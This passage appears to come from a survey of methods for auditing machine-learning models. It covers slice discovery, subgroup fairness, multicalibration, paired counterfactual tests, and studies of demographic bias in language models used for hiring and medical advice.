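The first part of the score rewards high error rates and the second penalises small groups. In an invented example, the model is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 loan applicants. The weight is 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments.

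| Group | Applicants | Errors | Error rate | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2,500 | 350 | 14% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Self-employed | 1,500 | 240 | 16% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Under 30 and self-employed | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| New to the country | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.29 | −2.33 |

With a threshold of 0.2, Slice Finder would report the self-employed and never examine the young self-employed, whose error rate is 40%. It would find them if the threshold were 0.4, while SliceLine ranks them first without a threshold.

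SliceLine avoids checking most combinations because a group cannot have more members, or more errors, than any broader group that contains it. For instance, there can be at most 150 self-employed newcomers, with at most 30 errors among them. Even if they reached both limits, their score would be −2.33, and a smaller group would score lower. SliceLine reports only groups with positive scores, so it can discard this group, and every narrower group inside it, without counting their members. It also discards groups below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger. This pruning never removes a group that meets SliceLine's criteria. In an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million feature values were common enough to keep, and the search covered combinations of up to six features in under 45 minutes.

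The same rules can exclude the people an audit is meant to protect. In the example, the model is wrong about newcomers twice as often as about applicants in general, yet SliceLine does not report them. A group of 150 would need an error rate of about 45% to get a positive score. Raising the weight to 0.99 would give the newcomers a score of 0.33, but no weight can make SliceLine report a group below the minimum size. An auditor who cares about rare groups should lower both limits and accept more false alarms. SliceLine has no significance test, so the auditor also needs to check its findings on new cases.

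To test Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues chose groups at random and reversed half of the labels in them. The search described above located these groups more accurately than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping groups, and much more accurately than ordinary clustering. Scores were lower on the census data than on artificial data, partly because the tools also found other groups on which the model may really have been failing, which counted as mistakes in the test.

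### Clustering images and other unstructured data

A photograph has no columns to combine. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, instead groups cases by their embeddings. For photographs, it takes these from CLIP, the model described earlier that links pictures with text. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that the cases come from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has four properties: its share of all cases, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings z, a distribution of true labels y, and a distribution of the audited model's predictions ŷ. Domino adjusts these to make the following quantity, the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

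Σᵢ ln [ Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

The outer sum runs over cases and the inner sum over clusters. A cluster contributes a lot if it is common and the case's embedding, label and prediction are all typical of it. Including labels and predictions makes clusters more likely to contain one kind of error, such as pictures of empty sky in which the model predicts a bird.

The weight γ sets how much labels and predictions matter compared with content. At γ = 0, Domino would group pictures only by what they show. Suppose a case's prediction has a probability of 0.8 in one cluster and 0.2 in another. At γ = 1, this difference favours the first cluster by a factor of four, and at γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, by a factor of about a million. Such a large weight makes sense because an embedding may contain over a hundred numbers, which would otherwise outweigh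 the label and the prediction. But if γ is too high, the pictures in a cluster may share a kind of error and nothing else. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when clusters look incoherent and raising it when they contain few errors.

Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which labels and predictions differ most. To describe a cluster in words, it averages the embeddings of the cluster's members and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The difference represents what is unusual about the cluster. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so Domino can then pick the phrase whose embedding best matches this difference.

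Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a known slice, or subset of the data, on which a model did badly because the slice was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or did not follow a misleading correlation. Their method, Domino, found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases. But for misleading correlations in photographs, sorting examples by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering, probably because those slices consist largely of one type of error, so separating false positives from false negatives largely isolates them.

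GEORGE, an older method published by Sohoni and colleagues in 2020, clusters the audited model's own internal representations within each class. It therefore needs access to the model's internals, while Domino needs only predictions. GEORGE's success depends on what the model has learned to represent. A model that relies on chest drains must represent them, so its representations can separate X-rays with and without drains. A model that never learned to recognise a rare type of case may represent it no differently from other cases. The Domino experiments fit this explanation. Embeddings from the audited models worked much worse than CLIP's overall, but the difference was far smaller for misleading correlations.

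Developers can also use clusters to repair a model. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) grouped texts by both their embeddings and predictions, then used a language model to write more training examples of the labels that were scarce in each cluster. On three text classification datasets, accuracy for the worst-off group was 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with GEORGE. Clusters can therefore be useful for training, though they may not correspond to groups a person would recognise.

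### Tests with planted failures

Nobody knows all the failures of an ordinary model, so a benchmark cannot normally measure how many a tool missed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved this by planting the failures. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained models to detect whether a picture contained a square. They mislabelled the training pictures that had chosen combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle. The models were almost always wrong on pictures with those combinations and about 99% accurate on the rest.

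A tool passed if it returned clusters made up at least 80% of pictures from the planted slice, and if those clusters together covered at least 80% of the slice. The researchers then repeated the experiment with real photographs from COCO, a standard collection, and lowered both limits to 50%. They compared their own method, PlaneSpot, with three others:

| Method | Planted slices found, simple shapes | Planted slices found, photographs |
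|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even with the easier standard, every method missed more than half of the planted slices in photographs. The tools did worse when a model had several failures, often merging two slices into one cluster. Most also did worse when more features defined a slice, as with a group defined by age, sex and skin tone together. Results also depended on the tools' settings, and someone auditing a real model has no list of its failures to help choose good ones. These percentages are a rough guide, because models that fail because of wrong labels may differ from those that fail because of a coverage gap. Even so, an auditor should not take an empty result as evidence that a model has no hidden failures.

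### What people conclude from a cluster

Someone has to work out what the pictures in a cluster mean before the cluster is of much use. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this by showing 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students wrote down what they thought the model was failing on, such as broccoli on a pizza.

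The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on the object in general. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The researchers' use of CLIP to find matching photographs may have favoured Domino.

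Even among the students' descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, only 60% were correct, about the same as for the two tools overall. One likely reason is that the tools select pictures the model got wrong. If a model recognises 90% of zebras standing next to people, a tool could return only pictures from the other 10%, and anyone who looked at them would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model can't recognise zebras next to people.

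People also described the same pictures differently. Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. One remedy is to treat a description as a guess and test it on new cases, as Johnson and colleagues did. They had to drop 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching photographs for each, so failures in rare groups are hard to confirm as well as hard to find.

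### Adding labels, concepts and hypotheses

More recent methods get information from people or from other models. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) proposed asking a person whether particular cases belong to the same slice. A classifier learns from the answers and then asks about the cases it is least sure of. The researchers tested this on online comments from a toxic-language detection dataset, using internal representations from Meta's language model Llama 3.1. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 membership labels, or 2%. The other three versions reached 81% to 83% accuracy with 1,000 to 3,500 labels, or about 8% to 28%.

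The method saves a lot of labour, but the experiment tested a narrower task than finding unknown failures, because people had already defined the slices and the classifier only had to learn which comments belonged. Accuracy can also overstate how well such a classifier works. If a fifth of comments belonged to a slice, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate. Slices based on readers' reactions were harder to learn than slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, which took only a few hundred labels, probably because those comments share obvious words.

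*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It takes the cases that a model got wrong and finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers. It then clusters the cases by the model's scores for these concepts and names the concepts that best explain each cluster.

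The researchers tested CB-SLICE on four image datasets with known slices, measuring precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. On a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, CB-SLICE scored 0.78 to 0.83, depending on how the model was trained, compared with 0.62 to 0.72 for Domino and about 0.2 for GEORGE. It also did best on two other datasets, but GEORGE roughly matched it in one of two tests on pictures of cats and dogs.

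CB-SLICE can also help trace a failure to a coverage gap. If the model gets a concept wrong, the fault is in how it detects concepts in the image. If it gets all the important concepts right but the label wrong, its training data may have included too few examples of that combination. In one such slice, a model that classified people's sex made errors on blond men without big noses. About 1.5% of the men in the data fit this description, compared with 22% of the women. A developer could respond by collecting more pictures of blond men. However, CB-SLICE works only with this type of model and needs a list of concepts that covers the failure. It could not identify chest drains as the cause of a failure, for example, if they were not on the list.

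*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible reasons for failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which can interpret images, scores how well each object fits that description. GH-ESD keeps the description if errors become more common as the fit improves. This suits object detection, where one picture may contain both correct and incorrect detections, and failures often depend on how objects relate to each other.

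The Apple team built a benchmark of 42 slices of real errors, half for detecting objects and half for marking their outlines. Experts defined the slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. In object detection, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. Extra training that emphasised partly hidden bicycles raised a detector's score on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training raised it to 28.6.

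GH-ESD tests for a trend by finding the steepest rise in errors within any window of cases, which may contain as few as five. The steepest of many slopes can easily be large by chance. The team also tried a rank correlation test, which gave almost the same overall results and still held after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so this weakness probably did not affect the main finding. More seriously, most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Those hypotheses alone scored 0.62, while hypotheses drawn from the dataset alone scored 0.21. The method may therefore be better at confirming familiar difficulties than at finding unfamiliar ones. It also cannot find failures on cases missing from the test data, a problem that developers sometimes address with generated test images.

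### The difficulty of checking every subgroup

Suppose a model's false positive rate is 40% for older men and younger women, and zero for younger men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 20% for each sex and 20% for each age group, so separate comparisons by sex and by age would show no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and asked whether an auditor could rule it out for every subgroup in a large class, such as all combinations of recorded features. They measured the harm to a subgroup as

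subgroup's share of people × |subgroup's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|

where both the share and the rates concern people who do not have the condition. Multiplying by the share means that a gap of 50 percentage points in 1% of people counts the same as a gap of 1 point in half of them.

Finding the worst subgroup is a prediction problem. Each person without the condition can be scored 1 if the model wrongly flags them and 0 if it does not, minus the overall false positive rate. Adding up the scores of a subgroup's members and dividing by the number of people without the condition gives the quantity above, apart from its sign. The subgroup with the largest total is therefore the one whose membership rule best predicts who gets a false alarm. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a subgroup is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, which is to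 find a rule from a given class that predicts noisy labels at least slightly better than chance whenever the class contains a rule that does clearly better. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no fast method solves this learning problem in every case, even for simple rules that combine a few features with "and".

Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Twenty yes-or-no features define 3.5 billion groups. By a standard bound, about 32,000 people without the condition would be enough to estimate, for every group, the share of people who belong to it and get a false alarm. With 95% confidence, all the estimates would be within 2 percentage points of the true values. But searching the groups one by one takes a long time, and each new feature triples their number.

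Auditing can still work in practice even though it is computationally hard in the worst case. SliceLine's exact search was fast on some large datasets, but on others with many correlated features, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit it to combinations of three or four features. Kearns and colleagues searched for unfairly treated subgroups with ordinary learning algorithms, which worked well enough in their experiments. If such a search finds a subgroup, anyone can check the gap on new data, but a better algorithm might still find one where the search found none.

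### Multicalibration

Another approach is to correct each failure as the search finds it. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extended calibration, the match between scores and actual outcomes, from a few named groups to every sufficiently large group in a rich class. The class might contain every group that a small decision tree can pick out, named or not.

The algorithm starts with any set of scores and looks for a group and a score range in which the average outcome differs from the average score. Suppose it finds that 50% of the self-employed applicants under 30 who score 0.3 later default. It raises their scores by 0.2 and continues searching. If they make up 2% of all applicants, this reduces the model's average squared error by 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. Every correction lowers the error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. If the algorithm corrects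 only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of people, it will stop after at most 10,000 corrections. Correcting one group's scores can create a gap in another group, but the algorithm can correct that gap later.

Unlike many fairness constraints, multicalibration does not require a developer to give up accuracy as measured by squared error. However, each step requires searching for a miscalibrated group, which is the same hard learning problem that Kearns and colleagues described. In practice, the guarantee covers only groups that the chosen learning algorithm can find. Multicalibration also does not equalise false positive rates, and Kleinberg and colleagues' result implies that it usually can't when base rates differ. If the labels are biased, the corrected scores will match the biased labels more closely.

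A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score match the average outcome in each group, without separating people by score. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe a version that fits a simple regression to predict a model's errors from embeddings, uses the regression to adjust the model's predictions, and repeats this several times. Nobody has to name the groups it corrects, but an auditor who wants to know who was affected still has to look at the cases and work out what they have in common.

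## What does changing one detail of a case show?

The methods described so far compare different people, so a gap between two groups may come from some other difference between them. Social scientists who study human employers avoid this problem by inventing applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of either white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, or Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back about one in ten applicants with white names and one in fifteen with Black names, a difference equal to the effect of eight extra years of experience.

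For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did about equally well on average, but the gap between them varied widely by company. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an average near zero can hide unequal treatment.

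In a paired test, an auditor submits two versions of a case that differ in one detail and checks whether the model's answer changes. This works if the model treats each query separately. Résumé experiments on employers can only compare averages, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor must either switch off the randomness or repeat each query several times.

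### Counting the cases that flip

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, turned this idea into a tool called Themis. Its main measure is

causal discrimination score = inputs whose output changes when only the protected attribute changes / all possible inputs

Suppose a lender's model approves green applicants if they have a high income and purple applicants if they have high savings.

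| Income | Savings | Green applicant | Purple applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | Yes | No |
| Low | High | No | Yes |
| Low | Low | No | No |

The model approves two of the four kinds of applicant in each group, so the two groups' approval rates are equal. But changing the applicant's group changes the decision in the two middle rows, so the causal discrimination score is 50%.

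The score gives every possible input equal weight, however rare. If income and savings were both high or both low for 90% of the lender's real customers, a customer's group would determine the outcome for only the other 10%. Galhotra and colleagues therefore also let auditors compute the score on a sample of typical cases.

Themis usually cannot try every input, so it draws inputs at random until the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), is small enough. Here r is the number of inputs tried so far, p is the share of them for which changing the detail changed the output, and z depends on the confidence level. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence (z = 2.58), Themis needs at most about 660 random inputs, plus the altered versions of each.

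Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight programs that predicted people's income or creditworthiness. One was a decision tree designed to avoid discriminating by sex. The rates at which it predicted a high income for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing a person's sex flipped 11.27% of its predictions, and changing their race flipped 38.4%. Their tool, Themis, can also change several attributes at once. Adding an attribute can never lower the share of predictions that flip, so once a set of attributes exceeds the auditor's limit, the tool can skip every larger set that contains it. In these tests, this shortcut reduced the number of inputs needed by a factor of 148 on average.

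Random sampling works poorly when flips are rare, so later tools search for them. Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay introduced in 2018, samples at random until it finds an input that flips, then makes small changes to that input's other features. Neighbouring inputs are likely to flip too, because they lie close to the same boundary between yes and no. Other tools build a simple copy of the model around one input and work out which new inputs would take a different path through it. A tool with access to the model's weights can instead use gradients to move directly towards the boundary. These searches give developers many examples to study or use for retraining. But they concentrate on inputs where the model fails, so the number of flips they find does not show how common flips are. An auditor still needs a random sample to estimate that.

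### Attributes that come in bundles

A paired test seems to rely on the assumption that one can change a person's race or sex and leave everything else alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake about what race and sex are. They ask the reader to imagine measuring the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection, attendance at Sunday Mass and acceptance of the Pope's authority. These are part of what being Catholic means rather than side effects of it, so it is unclear what would be left to measure.

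Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments, the gap vanished, because more women had applied to the competitive departments. The usual causal analysis treats choice of department as one effect of sex, which an analyst can hold fixed to see what other effects sex has. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so holding choice of department fixed removes some of what the analyst set out to study. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concludes that detecting discrimination requires not only asking what would have happened to a person of another race, but also an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of fair treatment.

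A name can suggest more than a person's race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. Respondents rated a Black person as lower in social class even when they knew that person's level of education. If a model treats two names differently, the difference could therefore be partly a response to class.

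It is hard to choose names that signal race without also signalling class. According to Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, people are more likely to recognise names like DaShawn and Tanisha as Black than names like Jalen and Nia, which are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. A researcher who avoids names that suggest a lower class may therefore weaken the signal of race. Names can also suggest age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose theirs from the birth records of 1974 to 1979, so an auditor who reuses their list today is using the names of people around 50.

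Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class explained their results. They found little relationship between a first name's callback rate and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. An address in a richer neighbourhood also helped applicants with Black names no more than it helped other applicants, which would be surprising if employers had mainly been worried about class.

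Several philosophers have defended these tests. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that a résumé experiment changes a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and observes how the employer responds. Researchers therefore don't need to know what the same person would be like with another race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, compare race to a colour. If a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object, we can say it pecked because the object was red or because it was crimson, and both explanations are true. Redness is still a cause, even though nobody can change the colour from red to blue without also changing the shade. In the same way, changing a name may be one way of changing race as an employer sees it. Researchers then have to state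 which details they count as part of race, and others can dispute the list.

Weinberger's reply works especially well for models, which respond only to the signals in their input. It also limits what a test can establish, since a model whose output doesn't change with the name may still respond to a postcode or a college. If changing the name does have an effect, the result does not settle whether the difference is wrong. The replies do not refute that part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument.

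### Matching people to realistic counterparts

Changing one field can also produce a record unlike any in the training data, and the model's outputs for such records may be erratic. For photographs, auditors can use image generators to make more plausible pairs. Changing one field also cannot reveal proxies, for the same reason that replacing it with random values cannot.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids both problems by matching every woman in a dataset to a realistic male counterpart. It chooses the matches that minimise the total distance between partners, a technique called optimal transport. With only one feature, such as years of experience, this means matching people by rank, so the least experienced woman is paired with the least experienced man. For larger datasets, it trains a neural network to produce approximate counterparts. The auditor then looks at the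 pairs in which the model gives the two partners different answers.

They tried this on artificial data with two features, hair length and work experience, and a hiring model designed to hire men and women at similar rates. It hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men. But of 10,000 women, the model rejected 715 whose counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. Both figures are well above the matching error, which produced flips of about 3% in each direction when the two groups were identical. The favoured women mostly had long hair, while the rejected ones had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model had raised its hiring rate for women by rewarding long hair. It would have scored zero for sex on Themis, since sex was not one of its inputs.

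Unlike a strict paired test, FlipTest may match people who differ in ways that matter. The 715 rejected women had much less work experience than their counterparts, and an employer may have good reason to care about that. The result also depends on how the auditor measures the distance between two people. The researchers treat a flip as a reason to investigate further, and rank the features that differ most between matched people to show where to look. In one check, they deliberately made a policing model rely too much on drug arrests, and this feature ranked first.

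### Language models that pass direct tests

Paired tests are easy to run on language models because an auditor can change any word of a prompt. A standard test is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2022. It contains about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of attribute, including age, religion and disability. A typical question describes two people, such as a woman and her grandmother paying with a phone app, and asks which of them found the app confusing. In the ambiguous version, the text does not settle the matter, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. The other version adds a sentence that settles it, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it.

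For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that pick a person) − 1]

Suppose a model correctly declines to pick anyone in 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, picks the stereotyped person in eight and picks the other person in two. Its bias score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06. A model that always picked the stereotyped person would score 1, and a model with no preference would score 0. Parrish and colleagues found that, on the questions with a definite answer, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the answer fitted the stereotype.

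BBQ has several weaknesses. The questions are public, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. The stereotypes are mainly American. A model can also do well by learning to choose "not enough information" whenever a question looks like a trap, but someone who must hire one of two applicants doesn't have that option. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared three tasks and found negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions, but much more in advice on salary negotiations.

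Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested for stereotypes without asking about them directly. They gave five language models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in Standardised American English. These prompts never mentioned race. The models had to describe the speaker, suggest a job, or decide a criminal case in which the text was the only evidence. They linked the African American English texts to more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of Standardised American English. When the prompt mentioned Black people, the newer models described them with much more positive adjectives. Training on human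 feedback had evidently improved what the models wrote about race without removing their response to dialect.

The trial was artificial, and dialect can signal class and region as well as race. The two texts also differed in many words, so this was a looser paired test. The trial still shows that a model that describes Black people favourably may treat someone worse if they write the way many Black people do.

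The other study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas. Bai and colleagues gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. If the list mixes words about home and work, the score is the share of Julia's words that concern home plus the share of Ben's words that concern work, minus 1. The score is 0 if the model's answers are unrelated to the stereotype and 1 if they match it completely. If seven of Julia's eight words concern home and seven of Ben's eight concern work, the score is 0.75.

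Eight models that did well on direct tests of bias still showed stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health. This alone proves little, because a model asked to pair names with words can use little except the associations in its training text. Bai and colleagues therefore asked the models to make decisions about imaginary people. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend people with white-sounding names as supervisors and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work. Such biases appeared mostly when a model had to choose between two people rather than judge one at a time.

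*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between direct and indirect tests in models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest version of Llama 3.1. Further prompting can sometimes help. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when asked whether it could be wrong. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases but not all.

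### Hiring audits with opposite results

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a close equivalent of the field experiments on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and required a yes or no answer on whether to offer a phone interview.

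GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. A small version of Llama 3.1 favoured Black names the most. The table compares it with GPT-3.5 on the 24,024 pairs.

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes only to the white name | 953 | 1,460 |
| Yes only to the Black name | 443 | 2,183 |
| Pairs with different answers | 5.8% | 15.2% |
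| Gap in interview rates | 2.1 points, favouring white names | 3.0 points, favouring Black names |

Themis would measure the third row, and a field experiment would measure the fourth. The two rows differ because many flips cancel out. Some flips may also have nothing to do with race, since any two names differ in other ways. An auditor could estimate how many by swapping two names of the same race. Flips unrelated to race should split about evenly between the two groups, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the split was more uneven than chance would produce. After a correction for testing 14 models, seven favoured Black names and six showed no significant gap.

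The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models fairer first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but only one of the models tested is from before 2024, and the experiment did not vary how the models were trained.

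Keita and colleagues found the opposite result for sex when they asked models about salary instead of an interview. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models then estimated salaries in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior personnel expert. On average, every model in both roles estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

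The men's and women's versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the women's used "empathetic" and "people manager", to imitate how people often describe men and women. The researchers then tested the two influences separately on 300 résumés, using four of the models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one acting as the expert. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the whole gap. Someone who looked only at the overall gap would have attributed it to the applicant's sex, when it came largely from job-related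 wording.

The same kind of model can favour women when it selects candidates and men when it estimates their pay. The audits used different résumés and signals, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference. An employer who uses a model for both tasks would need to test it on both.

### Prompt wording and realistic context

Many early audits used short, generic prompts, and telling the model not to discriminate was often enough to remove the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this result but found that it did not hold for more realistic prompts. They kept a warning against bias in every prompt and added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one model, Mistral Small,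 the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The largest gaps were about 12 points. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The effects of context were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta, the company that owns Facebook. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned in tests with the top-10% instruction. Removing the praise of diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models also favoured candidates from historically Black colleges when the résumé had no name, so deleting names would not have prevented the bias. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex worked much more reliably than instructions did.

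With the top-10% instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate in this experiment, so the researchers had to use an older version. When a model rejects or accepts almost everyone, changing a name can change few decisions, so a paired test will find no gap even if the model has a strong bias. A finding of no gap therefore means little unless the audit also reports how many candidates the model accepted.

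Context can also produce gaps against groups that employers have traditionally disadvantaged. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements given to six models that anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female candidates, and ones that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups greatly lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The effect came mainly from an explicit label of the candidate's group. Real applications rarely contain such a label, so these results may be less relevant to ordinary screening than those of audits that used names.

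Together, these audits give little support to any general claim about whom language models favour. They mostly tested small or older models, and changing the prompt or the question could change the size of a gap or reverse it. An employer would learn more by running a paired test with the prompt and model it intends to use, on the type of applicant it intends to assess.

### Medical advice

In paired tests of medical advice, it is not always clear which answer is better for the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that used 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social characteristics. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the nine models tested recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless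 or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. Patients with high incomes were more likely to be recommended advanced scans.

If a model gives different answers to two cases that differ only in a medically irrelevant detail, at least one of the answers is inappropriate. Finding out which one requires a doctor's judgement or a record of what happened to similar patients. A missing scan could delay a diagnosis, but an unnecessary invasive procedure could injure someone, so the answer that recommends more care is not always the better one. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, the effects of changing a detail varied with the task and the model. One of the models, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less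 pain medication.

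## How does testing under controlled conditions reveal gaps in the training data?

A paired test shows whether changing one detail changes a model's answer. With computer graphics or an image generator, an auditor can vary many details independently, such as a person's skin tone, age and pose, and the lighting. The results show the conditions in which the model fails, and the auditor can then check whether the training set lacked examples of those conditions. Finding the failures requires only the ability to give the model inputs and see its outputs, so an outsider can do it even when a company keeps its training data secret.

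Ordinary photographs rarely let auditors separate the effect of one feature from confounders such as lighting, but a simulator can show the same face under different lighting. Ten settings for each of six features make a million possible images, so auditors need a good way to choose which ones to test.

### Searching a simulator for failures

McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor (2018), in *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation*, tested four commercial face detectors, programs that find faces in a picture without identifying anyone. The detectors came from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Megvii, which calls its product Face++. The researchers put an artificial head and shoulders in a virtual room and varied six features:

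- skin type, from the lightest to the darkest of six types
- skin age, from smooth to heavily wrinkled
- the tilt of the head up or down, by up to 85 degrees
- the turn of the head to either side, by up to 145 degrees
- how wide the mouth was open
- how far the eyes were closed

The simulator could also change the lighting, but the experiment did not include it among the six features.

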